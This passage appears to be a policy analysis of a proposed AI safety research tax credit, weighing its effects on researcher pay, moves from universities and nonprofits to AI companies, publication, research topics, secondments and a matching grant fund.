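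The pay gap between industry and universities has widened. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US employment records. In 2001, the top 1% earned about $595,000 in industry and $301,000 in universities. By 2021, the figures were $1.94 million and $392,000, after adjusting for inflation.

Some nonprofits come much closer to company pay. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, offers $286,000 to $503,000 for the job of *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. Anthropic's range is nearly the same, so the remaining difference is mostly equity, which a nonprofit does not have.

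A company can already outbid most universities by far more than a 25% credit is worth. On pay alone, the credit might therefore matter more to well-funded nonprofits, whose salaries are close to what companies pay. An extra $100,000 could lead a researcher to choose Anthropic over METR, but it would rarely change a choice between Anthropic and a postdoctoral job.

Taxable stock pay generally counts as wages under the existing research credit. If a safety credit used the same definition, a company could claim a $250,000 credit for a $1 million pay package. Congress could avoid subsidizing the highest pay by capping the wages that count for each researcher, as it did with the employee retention credit.

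### Where the new staff would come from

The effect on outside research depends on whom the companies hire, and whether they would have hired them without the credit. Suppose AI companies add 30 safety researchers after a credit begins:

| Where the 30 researchers come from | Effect of the credit on outside staff | Effect on all safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and nonprofits, which cannot replace them | −30 | 0 |
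| Universities and nonprofits, which replace half of them with people new to safety | −15 | +15 |
| The companies' own capability teams | 0 | +30 |
| Universities and nonprofits, which cannot replace them, but the companies would have hired 20 of the 30 anyway | −10 | 0 |

In the last case, the credit does less harm to outside groups but is very poor value, because the government pays the companies for all 30 researchers and the total amount of safety research does not change.

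Supporters of a company credit hope for the third case, in which a company moves its own engineers from capability work to safety. This is plausible for jobs that mainly need engineering skill. For a job that needs years of experience in safety research, the company would have to recruit someone who already does it.

The 2025 survey found about 390 full-time equivalents working on AI safety at universities and nonprofits, in a field that was growing by about 21% a year. If their safety staff grew at the same rate, they would add about 80 people in a year, so losing 30 would only slow that growth.

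But these totals count all researchers equally. Training programs produce many junior safety researchers, but people experienced enough to supervise them are scarcer. If an institute loses the only person who can supervise its four junior staff, hiring another junior researcher will not solve the problem.

### Subsidies that raise scientists' pay

Most research spending goes on salaries, and it takes years to train a scientist. When a government pays for more research, employers may therefore compete for the same people and drive up their pay. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) tested this with US survey data on wages and found that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, particularly in defense-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering.

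Goolsbee concludes that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30% to 50% too high, because part of the extra spending pays for higher wages instead of more work. If that were true of a safety credit, each $1 of research it appeared to produce would really be $0.67 to $0.77.

Higher pay also hurts employers that get no subsidy. Suppose a credit raised the going rate for safety researchers by 5%. A nonprofit with 20 researchers on $200,000 each would need another $200,000 a year to keep them all, which is one researcher's salary. It might have to cut one position even if no company tried to hire its staff.

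Goolsbee studied direct government spending, not tax credits, and grants can raise pay too. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article about a proposal for more university research funding, uses Goolsbee's findings to argue that professors and their teams would get the higher wages. A grant at least gives its recipient money to pay the higher wages, while a company credit leaves the nonprofit to face them without help.

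More recent evidence also suggests that the supply of researchers responds weakly to rewards. *Defensive Hiring* matches US patents from 1970 to 2019 with estimates of their value based on stock prices. When patents in a field became 1% more valuable, the number of inventors in that field rose by only 0.14%, or 0.07% in the data since 1996. At those rates, a 25% rise in the rewards for safety research would attract only about 2% to 3.5% more people.

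These figures are probably too low for AI safety, a small field that can recruit from the rest of machine learning and that grew quickly without a credit. A credit would probably still raise pay in its first year or two, before many newcomers had enough experience to do the work.

### What happened when AI academics moved

Companies have drawn AI researchers out of universities for two decades without a safety credit. Akcigit and colleagues found that 48% of AI researchers worked in industry in 2001 and 68% in 2019. The share of university AI researchers who left each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% during the 2010s and early 2020s.

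That is a surprisingly small change for a large increase in top pay. Among the 131 university safety researchers in the 2025 survey, the same change would mean one or two more departures a year. Academics evidently do not all leave as soon as a company can pay them more, and a 25% credit would change pay much less than the AI boom did.

But companies tend to attract the researchers universities would most like to keep. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) compared researchers whose papers were accepted by the ICLR conference, which also makes rejected papers public, with similar researchers whose papers were rejected. Acceptance raised a researcher's chance of moving to one of six large technology companies by about 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. The effect was largest for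 students and postdoctoral researchers.

Researchers publish much less after they move to industry. Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who went to industry with similar academics who moved to another university. Those who went to industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year and obtained 530% more patents, and their earnings rose by 63%. Miserocchi and colleagues found that computer scientists who joined the six companies published about 57% fewer papers five years later than those who took tenure-track university jobs, and about 46% fewer on AI.

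Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 AI papers a year are missing from the public record as a result. They are cautious about this number because some researchers, to get hired, may publish unusually often just before a move.

Findings differ on the quality of the work that remains. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the six companies produced more highly cited AI papers, but fewer highly cited papers in the rest of computer science. A 2025 study by Jurowetzki and colleagues, summarized in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), found that AI researchers' work became less cited and less novel as they spent more time in industry.

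None of this research covers safety researchers specifically. The six companies include Google's parent, Alphabet, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Akcigit and colleagues also count almost everyone outside universities as working in industry, so an academic who joined a nonprofit institute would appear to have left for a company. Their results are better evidence about people who leave universities than about people who leave nonprofits.

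Scientists also have reasons to leave academia that have nothing to do with a credit. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) reports that barely half of the young US scientists in a 2026 survey thought they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than six months earlier. Not all of the rest will leave, but for those who do, a credit might affect only where they go next, and a job on a company's safety team could keep them in the field.

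### Whether the move does harm

A safety researcher may be able to do more useful work at an AI company. Suppose a researcher at an institute is trying to detect when a model gives an answer it has the information to recognize as false. At the company, the researcher can examine the internal calculations of an unreleased model, run experiments on thousands of chips and help build the detector into the product. At the institute, they might have to test the idea on a smaller model, publish it and hope a company uses it.

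But if the detector missed half the false answers, the researcher might need the company's permission to publish that result. The company could also move the researcher to another project, or close the team, as OpenAI did.

The fall in publications probably exaggerates how much less open AI safety research has become, because companies publish some of their safety research on their own websites. Research can also be useful without leading to a conference paper. A safeguard that protects millions of users could be more useful than several papers that nobody applies.

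Whether a researcher's move to a company lab helps safety depends on their work. If they need access to the company's models, the move may improve safety as well as their income. But a move by someone whose job is to check companies' claims harms safety, even if they run exactly the same tests afterward, because the public loses an independent check.

Outside researchers can sometimes get access without joining the company. METR has used a company's internal information about training in independent evaluations. But such access depends on the company's cooperation, and a small university group has less to offer in return than a well-known evaluator.

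### The topics companies choose

A move to a company can also change what a researcher studies. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reports that several studies have observed AI research narrowing as companies' role in it grew. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It sorts them by topic and considers whether each topic would help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its products more useful.

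| Topic | Share of papers | How it affects the company |
|---|---|---|
| Better training from human feedback | 39% | Makes chatbots more helpful |
| Interpretability | 24% | Helps engineers understand and improve models |
| Robustness | 13% | Lets customers use AI for more sensitive work |
| Safety evaluations | 11% | Helps satisfy regulators |
| Safety by design | 3% | Unlikely to improve current products |
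| Model organisms of misalignment | 1% | Could bring bad publicity or legal liability |
| Multi-agent safety | 0% | Makes agents work together better, but blame for failures is unclear |
| AI control | 0% | Could allow the use of models that are not fully trusted |

The remaining papers were about honesty, the tendency of AI systems to seek power, and ways to make models forget dangerous knowledge.

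Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting three of these topics. Safety by design means developing new kinds of AI that are safer from the start, perhaps with mathematical proofs. Model organisms are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the misbehavior. Multi-agent safety concerns harm from interactions between AI systems, such as when pricing programs learn to keep prices high.

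Companies may have worked on a topic even where the study shows a zero. Google DeepMind, for example, had published research relevant to multi-agent safety that did not meet the study's search criteria. Companies also keep some research private, particularly on robustness, because publishing a defense can help attackers defeat it.

Some of these gaps have narrowed since 2024. Anthropic's 2026 job advertisement, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, lists both AI control and model organisms among the team's current topics. Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to do more work on control if outside researchers showed it was promising. They also noted that Anthropic might be an exception on model organisms, since its researchers pioneered the approach. However, one company's advertisement is not evidence about the whole industry, and this one does not mention safety by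 design.

AI control is a good argument for keeping some researchers outside companies. In 2024, none of the companies' 80 papers covered the topic, while researchers elsewhere were developing it. If a credit had drawn those researchers into companies a few years earlier, they might have worked on human feedback instead. Once outsiders had shown that control was worth studying, a company with access to the best models was a natural place to continue the work.

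Evaluations are different, because companies have good reasons to work on them but may not want them to be very demanding. A company that designs its own test may choose one its model can pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend that governments and philanthropists support independent work on evaluations, regardless of how much companies do themselves.

### Requiring companies to publish

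A credit could come with conditions that limit the harm to outside research. For example, Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal includes a publication requirement, which might reduce the drop in publications that usually follows a researcher's move to industry.

The rule would need to apply to each project. Otherwise, a company could claim the credit for ten projects and publish only the three that made it look good. Congress could require the company to list its projects when it claimed the credit and repay the money for any it had not reported on within, say, 18 months. Results that would help attackers could go to a government body instead of the public.

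But a publication rule would not give researchers more freedom to choose their topics. A company could publish everything it learned about human feedback and still do no research into safety by design.

### Lending researchers to companies

In a secondment, a researcher works at a company for a limited time, with access to its models, but remains an employee of a university or nonprofit. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* describes a similar arrangement, in which METR has begun placing its own researchers inside leading AI companies to investigate incidents and test how well the companies monitor their AI agents.

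A safety credit could encourage secondments by covering what a company pays an institute for a researcher's time. The contract would need to protect the researcher's right to publish, or the company would gain an extra employee with little benefit to the public. Secondments could also lead researchers to take permanent jobs at the company. Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70% of AI researchers who left universities for industry were still in industry five years later.

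Universities and companies could cooperate much more on AI research. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, found that only 1,919 of 20,549 papers at two AI conferences from 2010 to 2023 had authors from both universities and companies. The share rose until about 2020 and then fell. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) found that academics and company researchers worked together on AI papers posted online from 2021 to 2025 much less often than they would have if authors had chosen partners at random.

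### An equal credit for outside research

Congress could also give companies the same credit for contracting with outside researchers as for employing their own. If a 25% safety credit copied the usual rule that only 65% of a contract payment counts, a $1 million project would cost a company $750,000 in-house and $837,500 at a university. With an equal credit, both would cost $750,000, and the company would no longer have a tax reason to hire the university's researchers instead of paying the university for the work.

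This is a simple way to protect jobs at universities and nonprofits that can attract company contracts. It would do less for their independence, because the company would still choose the questions. Delaney and colleagues compare outside evaluators with financial auditors, who may be too lenient if they want the client to hire them again.

Company funding may also subtly influence research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that industry-funded papers get more citations than other AI papers and are about 2% more likely to cite other industry-funded work. This difference is small and does not show that companies distort the results. A researcher who wants to study a topic no company will fund would still need a grant.

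### A matching grant fund

To support that kind of research, Congress could pair tax credits for companies with grants for outside groups. If companies claimed $100 million of safety credits in a year, a fund that matched them dollar for dollar would have $100 million for universities and nonprofits. It could prioritize independent evaluations and topics that companies neglect. Britain already supports one of these topics through a £59 million government program on AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, as Delaney and colleagues mention.

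At $250,000 a year per researcher, including some other costs, $100 million would pay for 400 people for a year, slightly more than the 2025 survey found at all universities and nonprofits. The fund could not hire that many experienced researchers in its first year, and if it tried, it would compete with the companies for the same people and push up everyone's pay.

The fund would therefore need to spend part of its money on training. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, argues that subsidies for companies' research cannot work well unless universities respond by training more scientists. Research grants can help because they often pay for students. According to Conversable Economist's *How Much Does Federal R&D Pay Off?* (2026), a 2026 Congressional Budget Office paper counts this benefit in one of its two methods of valuing federal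 research, which is based on how the spending increases the number and education of researchers.

A matching fund would also need protection from budget cuts. If the credit were permanent but Congress had to approve the grants every year, companies could keep their subsidy after outside researchers lost theirs. Congress could link the two by suspending the credit in any year it did not pay for the fund.
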